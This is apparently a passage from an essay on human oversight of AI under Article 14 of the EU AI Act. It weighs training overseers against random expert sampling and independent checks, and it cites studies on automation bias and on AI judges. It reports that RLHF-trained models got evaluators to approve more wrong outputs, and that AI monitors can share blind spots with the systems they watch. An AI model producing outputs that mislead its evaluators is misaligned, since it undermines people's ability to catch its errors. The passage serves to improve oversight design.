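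Little evidence supports relying on awareness alone as a safeguard. Skitka's lesson on automation bias, probably the closest match to what Article 14 describes, helped students resist wrong recommendations but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Warnings alone left most of the Berlin students unprepared for the first missed alarm and had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

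Article 14 also names only automation bias, not the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. An overseer who rejects many correct recommendations may look properly aware of automation bias, even though her decisions harm loan or job applicants. The article's other requirements could prevent this, since someone who understands a system's limits and interprets its output correctly should know when to accept it. A good test of compliance would mix known errors into an overseer's work and measure how many she catches and how much correct advice she rejects.

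The Act relies on more than awareness in one case. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This checks each decision, though its value depends on the two people not making the same mistakes.

### Training overseers, or relying on other checks

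The case for training starts with the fact that people do catch errors made by stronger AI systems. They did in the court study and on Jain and colleagues' uncertain sentences, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment they were about as good as the AI on some tests of deception. Someone also has to decide what to do when a tool raises an alarm or two AI systems disagree, and an overseer who doesn't understand the task can only guess which to believe.

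Practice at the task seems especially useful. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience, they judged the sentences better on their own. The AI's evidence then stopped helping them, and its verdicts and explanations began to make their judgements worse. The raters had become better at checking facts, which is different from becoming more sceptical of AI.

The case against relying on training people is that effort and experience may not be enough to catch errors. Wen and colleagues recruited people with relevant skills, paid them more for correct judgements and gave them the source passage or a way to run the program. These evaluators still approved far more wrong outputs after the model was trained with RLHF. Telling them to be careful would have done little about errors that passed their checks. It might have made them reject more good programs, because it would not have helped them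 tell good programs from bad ones.

But those people had only a few minutes. Groups of readers with no time limit had established the right answers to the same questions. This suggests having experts thoroughly examine a small random sample of the AI's work while others handle the routine cases. If experts find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Sampling therefore provides the accuracy figure needed for the threshold rule, and repeating it after each update would show whether that figure has changed.

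Sampling can't stop a particular error from doing harm, because most cases go unexamined. If a single mistake could be disastrous or impossible to reverse, a person or another system has to check the AI's decision before it takes effect. A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their failures are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same errors. Xu and colleagues point out that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

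Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges show the value of using different models. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. When the seven judges were drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Human overseers can lose their independence in a similar way if they all see the same AI's verdict before giving their own.

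Whether to train overseers or use other checks depends mainly on whether they could recognise an error if they looked closely. A loan officer can learn to compare an AI's summary with the applicant's bank statements, so training and enough time should help her. If she can't judge the answer even after a careful look, more doubt won't give her the knowledge she lacks, and she needs better evidence or a separate check by someone who can judge it.

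That boundary moves as systems and people change. The assistance that helped Jain and colleagues' raters when they were new didn't help the same pool once they had practised, and a better AI would leave different errors for them to find. An employer who tests an arrangement only when introducing it may keep using it long after it has stopped working. Repeating the test with a realistic share of planted errors would show whether the overseers are still improving on the AI's decisions.
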